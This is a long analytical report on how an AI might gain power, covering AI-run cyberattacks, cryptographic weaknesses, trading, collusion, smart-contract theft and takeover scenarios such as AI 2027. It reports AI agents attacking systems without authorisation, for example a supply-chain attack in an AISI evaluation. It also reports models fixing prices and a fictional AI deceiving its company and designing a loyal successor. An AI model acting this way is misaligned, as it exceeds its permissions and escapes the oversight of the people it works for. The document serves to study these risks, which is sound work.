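Criminals have adopted these abilities within months. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attack program that exploits a previously unknown flaw, the first of its kind that the company believes was developed with AI. Google thinks it may have stopped the attacker from using it widely. By September, its investigators had seen an attacker use a chatbot to plan, build and carry out the theft of thousands of login credentials in under six hours. They had not seen an attack that ran with no human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

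*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers had found by November. It looks for newly published software fixes, works out which flaws they reveal and attacks websites that haven't installed them. Its targets included French media, entertainment and education sites. The researchers did not name the group behind it, but the code contained comments in Russian.

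Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated autonomous attacks to still be three to six months away. Current systems exploit fairly simple flaws and leave many traces, which helps defenders spot them. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers still mostly use known, unpatched flaws, but with much greater speed and scale.

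From 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker gave AI agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters and left them to attack online shops and company websites. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, could watch the campaign closely because the hacker had left the control software open to the internet. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială* reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100. Successful attacks took about 23 hours on average. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions* reports Fagerland's estimate that the campaign cost about $5,000, or $50 for each break-in.

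A hundred break-ins at 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A day per site is not especially fast, so the agents' advantage was mostly in cost and numbers. Their gains also seem limited. The home-appliance company SharkNinja said the attack affected a separate site with only product support information, and the machinery maker Deere found no evidence that anyone had reached sensitive data. Companies have an interest in playing down such incidents, but breaking into a public website gives an attacker far less power than controlling the company that owns it.

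The security firm Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, thinks that well-funded states still have an advantage in long operations against a chosen target. A takeover attempt would depend more on such operations than on finding whichever websites are vulnerable.

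### Attacks that nobody ordered

A person started each of those campaigns. But in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto reports that the agent did not appear to be aiming at specific targets. OpenAI later concluded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

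During a routine AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software or services that other people rely on. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

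These incidents suggest that an AI may attack without being told to, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI would try to take control of a society.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments private and lets computers verify each other's identity. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so writing the software more carefully would not remove them.

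The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. They also say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that the US standards agency NIST chose because they should withstand quantum computers. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, describe the methods or give exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power an attack would need or what it would expose.

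The announcement still goes further than earlier results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but neither affected any system in use.

Finding a mathematical weakness in cryptography takes thought and computing, which AI can now supply quickly, but replacing the cryptography means changing software and equipment in every organisation that uses it. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the US National Security Agency has urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their switch to the new standards immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic, which understand the problem, had planned to take several years to switch and now aim to finish in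 the first half of 2027.

An AI that discovered such a weakness and kept it secret could exploit it until someone else found it. That might not take long, since two companies made their discoveries separately within months of each other. But defenders would have no reason to hurry while the weakness was secret, and slow organisations would stay exposed for years even after it became public.

### Why fixes arrive slowly

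In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them.

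By 22 May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes, so this share understates how many flaws maintainers would eventually fix. But maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses using a different Claude model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to rely on volunteers.

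Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models. The security firm VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the published data after five months, although it agrees that AI is very useful for finding flaws.

Installing a fix also takes time, and often requires testing it first and shutting the system down for a while. Industrial control systems and medical devices are among the slowest to change, since their operators may have to wait for scheduled maintenance or for the manufacturer. Slow diffusion therefore holds back defence more than attack, because attackers only need to update their own tools.

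Installing a fix immediately risks breaking a working system, but testing it carefully first leaves an organisation open to attack for longer. The volume of fixes makes this problem worse. Microsoft's monthly security release addressed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

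A series of failures that November showed the risks of the first choice. Within about a week, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), where a network fault stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on fixes for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP.

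The other outages had different official explanations, including a software defect at Microsoft and overloaded equipment at the FAA. TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) notes that the timing alone does not establish a common cause, and officials found no evidence of a cyberattack. Only the NSA's outage has been officially linked to hurried patching.

### What still slows an attacker

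Researchers who study conflict have long asked why disruptive cyberattacks seldom decide conflicts. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that a hacker has to trade off speed, the intensity of the effect and control over it. A fast operation leaves less time to learn how the target works, and a more destructive one is more likely to go wrong or expose the attacker. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) found that cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

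The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid shows several of the difficulties of cyberattacks on infrastructure. The hackers had to gain access to three regional power companies separately, and they spent months inside the companies' networks before cutting off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored the supply within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand, and the damage was mostly reversible.

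Industrial equipment is another obstacle because it differs from site to site. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, searched for the arrangement of controllers at one plant. It spread to many other computers without harming the machinery attached to them. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium.

AI weakens some of these limits more than others. It makes access much cheaper, as the $50 break-ins show, and it could study many power companies at the same time and read an unfamiliar plant's manuals far faster than a person. But an attacker can rarely copy a power station and run a thousand attempts on it, and a simulation helps only as far as it matches the real equipment. AI therefore loses some of the fast feedback that makes it effective against software when that software controls machinery. Mythos Preview's success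 against AISI's industrial range involved one simulated system, so it does not show how much work another plant would take. An attacker's intelligence also does little to prevent repairs, which depend on spare parts, backups and engineers who can work by hand.

AI cyberattacks may still be more dangerous than past conflicts suggest, because the attackers in those conflicts were human teams with limited time, and governments often held back for fear of retaliation. Targets are also less varied than they look, because many share the same software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank or email provider. An AI that found several such flaws could enter many organisations without starting from scratch each time, though it would still have to keep control of them afterwards.

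### Whether defenders gain more in the long run

The most hopeful evidence for defenders comes from Firefox. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that it fixed 22 security flaws in one release with the help of an earlier Claude model and 271 in a later release with Mythos Preview. Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can search their code before anyone else sees it and rewrite important parts in programming languages that rule out whole classes of error, and one fix protects every copy that installs it. If new code contains few flaws and developers gradually repair or replace old code, better AI would leave attackers with fewer and fewer flaws to find.

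Anthropic expects hacking to become far less common in such a world. In August 2026, it joined OpenAI and others in a public letter urging organisations to use the current "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

The reply is that Firefox is an unusually favourable case, because it has a skilled team and updates itself, whereas a hospital scanner may run old software for a decade. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in the Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Developers also keep introducing new flaws as they write new code. Even perfect software would not stop an attacker who had stolen a password or talked an employee into giving one away.

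Both sides could be right about different periods. Defenders would gain if AI found and fixed flaws faster than programmers created them, but the organisations slowest to install the fixes would benefit last. Downloadable models currently lag the best models in hacking ability by about half a year. That is long enough to update most browsers, but probably not the software in most factories, hospitals and power stations.

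## Simulations and market records on financial manipulation

An AI that can write persuasively and break into computers could use those skills to get money through trading, running businesses, fraud or theft. It might also disrupt markets just to do damage, as in Charles Jones's example of a hacked financial system. So far, AI has mostly failed at trading and has improved at running small businesses. It has done best at simulated thefts from programs that hold cryptocurrency.

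### Trading for profit

Four times, under different rules, a public contest called Alpha Arena gave eight leading models $10,000 each to trade American technology stocks for two weeks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models together lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. The models traded too often and misjudged how much to buy.

Two weeks is too short to tell skill from luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed a rising market, a falling one and a crash, showing the models each headline only from the minute it had appeared. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 91 runs of six models, none earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. The models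 did no better than randomly chosen stocks from the same industries.

Tests with other assets gave similar results. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 AI agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a second group that traded mostly with pretend money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting the direction of prices. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents that traded options (contracts whose value depends on a later price) typically lost money in every task. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports losses from betting on a simulated football season.

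*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is an apparent exception. It reports that a trading system gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 14.4%. But the account held simulated money, fell further than the fund along the way and ran on fixed fallback rules. The researchers tested the versions with language models only by replaying past data, so the gain is weak evidence that the models trade well.

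Professional investors have had more success. The hedge fund firm Bridgewater runs a fund that relies mainly on machine learning. The fund has raised more than $5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Sen, reporting for Reuters, puts its 2025 return at 11.9%, compared with about 17% for the S&P 500 and 33% for Bridgewater's main fund. The comparison is rough because the funds take different risks.

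Public contests may underestimate how well AI can trade, because the models in them lack a hedge fund's private research and fast trading systems. Anyone whose AI did beat the market would also have good reason to keep it secret.

### Running a business

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claude ran in the company's offices, while people delivered the goods and filled the shelves. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claude into selling metal cubes at a loss. Newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, but Claude was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign an onion contract that American law forbids, but an employee stepped in. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

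*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. *What happens when AI runs a store* (Sources) reports that the AI at one of them, a coffee shop in Stockholm, handles permit applications and orders beans.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, also runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000. An AI could run thousands of such businesses at once, but real ones would need premises, stock and customers.

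### Collusion without an agreement

In a version of the simulation with rival vending machines, three models emailed one another and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, an average of $11,182. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, though it refused to commit insurance fraud.

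Simpler programs can learn to collude without communicating. Each one tries different prices and repeats those that earned the most. If a price cut makes its rival cut prices too, the program may learn that undercutting lowers its profits, and both then keep their prices high. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two competing firms and found that their programs could reach this outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. 50,000 rounds take about 14 hours if prices change every second, but 137 years if they change once a day.

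The same thing can happen in financial markets. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which several trading programs with information about an asset's value learn to trade on it less aggressively than competition would normally force them to. The price then reflects less of their information, and they all earn more. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) found in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* that programs bidding in simulated electricity markets also sometimes learned to keep prices high.

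This is good evidence that collusion can arise without instructions, at least in small simulated markets with fixed rules. It matters less for a takeover, because an AI that controlled many trading accounts could coordinate them directly. It would then have the same problems as any other very large trader.

### Theft from blockchain contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds and moves cryptocurrency without anyone approving each payment. Its code is usually public, so researchers can test an attack on a copy and measure exactly how much money it would have taken.

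Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran such tests in 2025, entirely in simulation. The sums shrank sharply as the conditions became more realistic:

| Contracts tested | Simulated theft |
|---|---|
| 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025 | $550.1 million |
| Those robbed after the models' training data ended | $4.6 million |
| 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws | $3,694 |

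The models may have read about many of the attacks in the first group. The second test removed most of that advantage, but every contract in it still had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. Only the last test resembled a search for new targets. One run of GPT-5 over those contracts cost $3,476 and would have made a net profit of $218.

Better models would find more flaws at lower cost. On contracts robbed in 2025, the best models' simulated takings doubled about every 1.3 months. But Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex the attack was. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million in simulated takings.

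Real thefts are just as uneven. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 past attacks with a median profit of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million. The largest brought in $513 million, almost half of the total. On 200 of these cases, the best AI agent took a simulated $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, though the researchers had told it which part of each contract was flawed. The agents found repairing contracts harder than stealing from them. In 388 of the 541 cases, nobody could have repaired the contract because it had no built-in way to be updated.

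*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that losses from faults in smart contracts are often instant and irreversible, unlike those from many other software faults. Cryptocurrency thefts can also be large. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Theft of cryptocurrency is therefore the most plausible way for a hostile AI to get a lot of money quickly. The evidence on fraud is thinner, and the fraudsters on Dread rarely mentioned AI when they discussed getting the money out.

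### Sudden crashes and bank runs

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within minutes. It regained most of the loss in about 20 minutes and closed down 3.2%. American regulators found that one firm's program had begun selling $4.1 billion of futures in an already nervous market, and that fast trading programs had then passed the contracts back and forth before many of those programs stopped trading. A five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in that market.

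On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell about 0.9% within about three minutes, reducing the value of its companies by about $136 billion. It recovered a few minutes later, once people learned that the report was false. The hackers did not gain that amount. To profit, they would have had to bet on a fall beforehand and buy back before the recovery, and regulators can look for traders who did that.

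Prices recovered quickly both times because nothing had happened to the companies. A bank run can do lasting damage because the withdrawals themselves can ruin the bank. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning. The bank had already made large losses, so a rumour alone might not have been enough. Within days, the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, which helped stop the panic from spreading.

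AI agents might make runs more likely. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was healthy. Each time they stayed and lost money, they became more likely to withdraw, and once they had withdrawn, they could not learn that staying was safe. Language models never withdrew from a healthy fund, but when the fund's condition was uncertain, identical models with the same instructions made different choices.

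### What central banks and Brunnermeier expect

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden warned that this could change quickly, and that agents reacting in the same way to the same event could worsen a market fall. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is simulating such herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or halt trading.

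The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier is less confident that such controls would work. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI agents understand people much better than people understand them. Human traders who could not tell why prices were falling would be reluctant to buy, so prices would keep falling. AI traders could learn to profit from trading halts. Switching them off could make matters worse, because programs like them supply most of the market's buying and selling. The AI traders might even manoeuvre a central bank into having to rescue them.

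Brunnermeier calls this speculative and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh its risks. The rescue scenario is the closest this literature comes to an AI using markets to extract something from a government, but the central bank would keep its legal powers and could change its rules afterwards. Brunnermeier recommends simpler rules and a separate market for human traders, so that trading could continue if the AI market failed.

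### Why gains are hard to enlarge and keep

A trader who buys a lot of something drives up its price. As a rule of thumb, the increase is proportional to the square root of the order's size. If a share's price normally varies by 2% a day, buying 1% of the day's trading volume raises it by about 0.2%, and buying 25% raises it by about 1%. A trader who is certain that the share will rise by 1% therefore gains nothing by buying more than 25% of the day's volume. Greater intelligence might help a trader find more such opportunities, but it does not make any of them larger.

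Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned an average of about 66% a year before fees over three decades, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. But the firm has kept the fund at around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because its methods would not work with much more money. Profits also shrink when rivals find the same pattern, and an AI's rivals would be using AI too.

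Exchanges can also reverse a gain by cancelling trades. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from normal. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades after the price more than doubled within hours, and English courts upheld the decision. Banks can stop payments. In 2016, hackers tried to move almost $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York, but only $101 million got through, and the central bank soon recovered $20 million of that.

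Stolen cryptocurrency is harder to recover, but a thief who wants ordinary money usually must use an exchange that checks customers' identities and can freeze their accounts. An AI could use false documents or pay people to open accounts for it, though each helper could inform the police.

Law enforcement can be slow, however. American prosecutors blamed the 2010 crash partly on false orders by a British trader, Navinder Sarao, but police did not arrest him until almost five years later. An AI might spend the money it made from manipulation well within that time.

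### What money can buy

Computing power is probably the quickest thing to buy. An AI could rent chips by the hour and run more copies of itself, as long as the data centre's owner did not notice and cut it off.

Hiring takes longer. The $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit would pay 10,000 people $100,000 a year for 18 months. Recruiting that many people would take an AI months and require a company, bank accounts and a believable story. People who had agreed to do ordinary work could also refuse to help it seize power. Political influence is no easier to buy quickly, as the heavy spending on AI-generated advertisements for the American midterms suggests.

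North Korea shows that stolen money can support physical power. United Nations experts have reported that it uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes. But it already had territory, an army and factories, and had been working on nuclear weapons for decades.

An AI that had to start from nothing would face much the same delays as a drug company. The same $1.5 billion would pay for at least one large osteoporosis trial but could not shorten the years of follow-up. The chipmaker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and, despite ample money and government support, did not begin large-scale production there until late 2024. Large grid transformers can take two years or more to arrive.

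Money can sometimes shorten the wait. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, partly by using an empty factory and bringing in its own gas turbines. But the factories that made the chips were already running. Once those factories are at capacity, a buyer who wants more chips has to outbid other customers or wait for new factories.

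## Scenario studies of the step from digital access to lasting control

Money, stolen passwords and persuaded officials help an AI take over only if it can turn them into power that nobody can take back. No experiment has tested that step, so people who study it mostly write scenarios. A scenario study describes a possible future event by event, to show what would have to happen and in what order. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, for example, describes five futures, ranging from a new slump in AI to an explosive acceleration, so that governments can check their policies against all of them. The centre chose them for variety as well as plausibility.

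Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine and therefore to believe, but not more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them alone.

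Takeover scenarios are more useful for showing which assumptions matter most than for ruling out takeover. Even if one scenario has a weak step, an AI might succeed in some other way.

### How the AI gains power in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known scenarios, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it one of many possible futures and think AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than in their story.

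In the ending where AI takes over, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's.

| Date in the story | What happens | What the AI relies on |
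|---|---|---|
| November–December 2027 | The committee and senior officials come to trust Agent-5 | Persuasion |
| First half of 2028 | Agent-5 runs OpenBrain's computers almost unsupervised | Access that people gave it, and cyber ability |
| Second half of 2028 | The United States and China build factories and weapons under AI direction | Persuasion, human workers and then robots |
| 2029 | The two countries replace their AIs with a joint one, which secretly serves neither | A bargain between the AIs |
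| Mid-2030 | The joint AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | Biology and robots |

Persuasion matters at almost every stage of the scenario, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't assume that an AI could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 gives good advice, trades favours and lobbies, and they think the plot would still work if it were only as good at this as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Most of the officials already want to believe that the AI is safe, because they are afraid of losing to China.

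Hacking plays a smaller part than the experiments on AI cyberattack might suggest. OpenBrain has already put its AI in charge of the company's computer security, so the AI seldom has to break in anywhere. Biology plays a part only at the very end, when the AI already has an army of drones.

Building the robots is the slowest part. Human workers put up the first factories in special zones where governments have waived most regulations, following instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. On its own, the robot economy would double in about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues support this rate by citing the conversion of civilian factories during the Second World War, and they estimate that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make its own machine tools or chips,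 and TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than four years to reach large-scale production.

In "AI 2027", whether takeover comes before the benefits depends on what counts as takeover. Most diseases are curable and poverty is gone by 2029, a year before the AI starts killing people. But Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. Even then, Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. In this scenario, people lose control before they get most of the benefits, but the AI has to deliver many of those benefits before it can do without people.

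### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that the scenario is one-sided. The leading AI gains almost unlimited powers, he argues, while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though the scenario has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument.

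He starts with the biological attack. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it to a third of what remained, and strengthening the immune system might reduce it by another third. Together, these measures would cut the spread 18-fold. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so this would bring that number to about one or below, and outbreaks would tend to die out.

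These are rough guesses, and they multiply in this way only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Buterin concedes that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with all these defences. But he thinks imperfect defences could still deter an AI that already held a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose from an attack that partly failed.

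Installing the lamps and filters in millions of buildings would take a long time at today's pace. Buterin replies that the scenario assumes much faster construction. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters by then. His point is hard to answer within the scenario, because there would have to be a reason why the attacker would build so much faster than everyone else.

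He finds the other two attacks just as uncertain. In computer security, he expects defenders to win eventually, because developers will use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. Against persuasion, he wants people to have a personal AI, running on their own device, that warns them about manipulation. In a crisis that lasted only a few years, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some programmers to have one.

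Buterin lists three conditions for defences to work. Local authorities must control physical security without depending on the hostile AI, the AI must be unable to disable all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not be met, depending on what governments buy in the next few years.

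### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that the second-strongest AI would not be on our side. In his scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to people, and he imagines OpenBrain buying, merging with or outcompeting its American rivals. The only other AI of similar strength, a Chinese one, is also misaligned. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who joined the discussion, adds that AI would create the defences Buterin describes. If the best AIs were all allied against people, they could avoid inventing any defence that stood in their way, or make a poor version of it. He doubts that hundreds of AI companies would help much, because they would train their models with similar methods and data.

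This gives the reason that Buterin's objection calls for, but it makes the argument depend more on politics and less on technology. Defences fail in this version because one group of AIs controls nearly all advanced research. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that the AIs could hold back so much without anyone noticing. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence that the AI was holding back.

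Kokotajlo thinks the AI could explain such gaps away, much as companies today can neglect a reform that outsiders recommend without being thought evil. The researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would have far more influence over the AI than a few campaigners have over a company. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining that managers trusted the AI and only a few employees were worried. They therefore disagree mainly about how suspicious people would be, and nobody has good evidence on that.

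Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed. Davidson replies that a six-month lag seems fine if building infrastructure and taking over both take several years.

A simple calculation supports Davidson on factories and robots. If both sides' industry doubles every year, as in the scenario, a rival that starts six months late always has about 71% as much industry as the leader. If industry doubled every month, the rival would have less than 2% as much. A short lead therefore matters less when physical construction is slower. The calculation doesn't cover a lead in ideas, and it assumes that the rival starts with comparable factories and can use them freely.

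The AI race has so far been closer than the one in the scenario, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. Kokotajlo had written that he would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, provided at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubted that any would, because making an AI trustworthy might set a company back by more than three months.

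Finnveden warns that if none of the AIs were trustworthy, they might join forces against people and divide what they gained. Davidson asks why they would prefer one another to people. An AI could report the others in exchange for a reward, and people can back their promises with courts and contracts, which rebelling AIs can't. Finnveden agrees that such offers are worth making but doubts that people would offer enough. Another participant thinks a superintelligent AI would break any deal once it no longer needed people.

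Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, raised a broader objection to the hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He argued that societies rarely build defences before a disaster and often fail to build them afterwards. The slow installation of software fixes, described earlier, suggests that he is right about the present, but it is less clear that he would be right about a world with enough cheap robots to install defensive equipment.

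In the same discussion, Kokotajlo says a conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single strike. He still expects humans to lose if the strongest AI is hostile and already has the government's trust. A country whose power grid could withstand hacking would also have to defeat the robot armies of the world's two largest economies.

### Nanotechnology without experiments

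The AI in the scenario needs about a year to get from political influence to factories that make a million robots a month. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* describes a physical route that would take no robot army and perhaps very little time. An AI works out on a computer how to make proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny factory. It gets people who don't know what the proteins are for to make them, and the factory builds better factories until the AI has machines that could kill everyone at once.

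Nobody has built such a factory or shown that one is possible. Critics mainly doubt that an AI could design one without many rounds of experiment. Knowing the laws of physics is not enough, because the exact equations are far too big to solve. To describe 28 electrons in a salt crystal, a computer has to track 84 coordinates. Even if each coordinate could take only ten values, the complete description would contain 10^84 numbers, more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

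Physicists therefore use approximations, which can be badly wrong. One of the more accurate methods gave a value about 8% off for a basic electrical property of diamond, a very simple crystal. The parts of a molecular factory would interact in more complicated ways, and a mistake in one part could stop the rest from working. Some necessary facts, such as which impurities a particular sample contains, can't be calculated at all.

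People who take the idea seriously reply that the AI could choose what to build. Engineers can't predict every swirl of water in a pipe, but they can design a pipe that delivers water reliably. An AI would need only one design, out of an enormous number, that it could predict well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could also run many experiments at once. Critics answer that engineers usually found their reliable designs through a lot of trial and error, as they did with the transistor.

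GPT-6.2's first attempts at protein design give the critics some support. Those proteins only had to attach to a target, and about nine in ten candidates didn't. An AI could order twenty versions of every part, but somebody would have to test which ones worked before putting them together, which is itself a round of experiments. Each further round takes time and involves people who might notice something odd. Later models will do better, and AI's recent successes in mathematics are a good reason to be cautious about saying what it will never be able to calculate, but designing a factory that works the first time is still much harder than designing proteins that sometimes attach to a target.

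This dispute affects how quickly both medicine and a takeover could proceed. An AI that could design molecular machines without experiments could presumably design excellent drugs the same way, eliminating most of the years of laboratory work that come before human trials. Anyone who expects a takeover by nanotechnology within weeks should therefore also expect many very good drug candidates to appear suddenly. The attacker would still have an advantage, because patients would have to wait for the trials.

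### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines what an AI would need to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team then tried to disprove it by considering three kinds of attack an AI might make.

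| Route | What the AI would need | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
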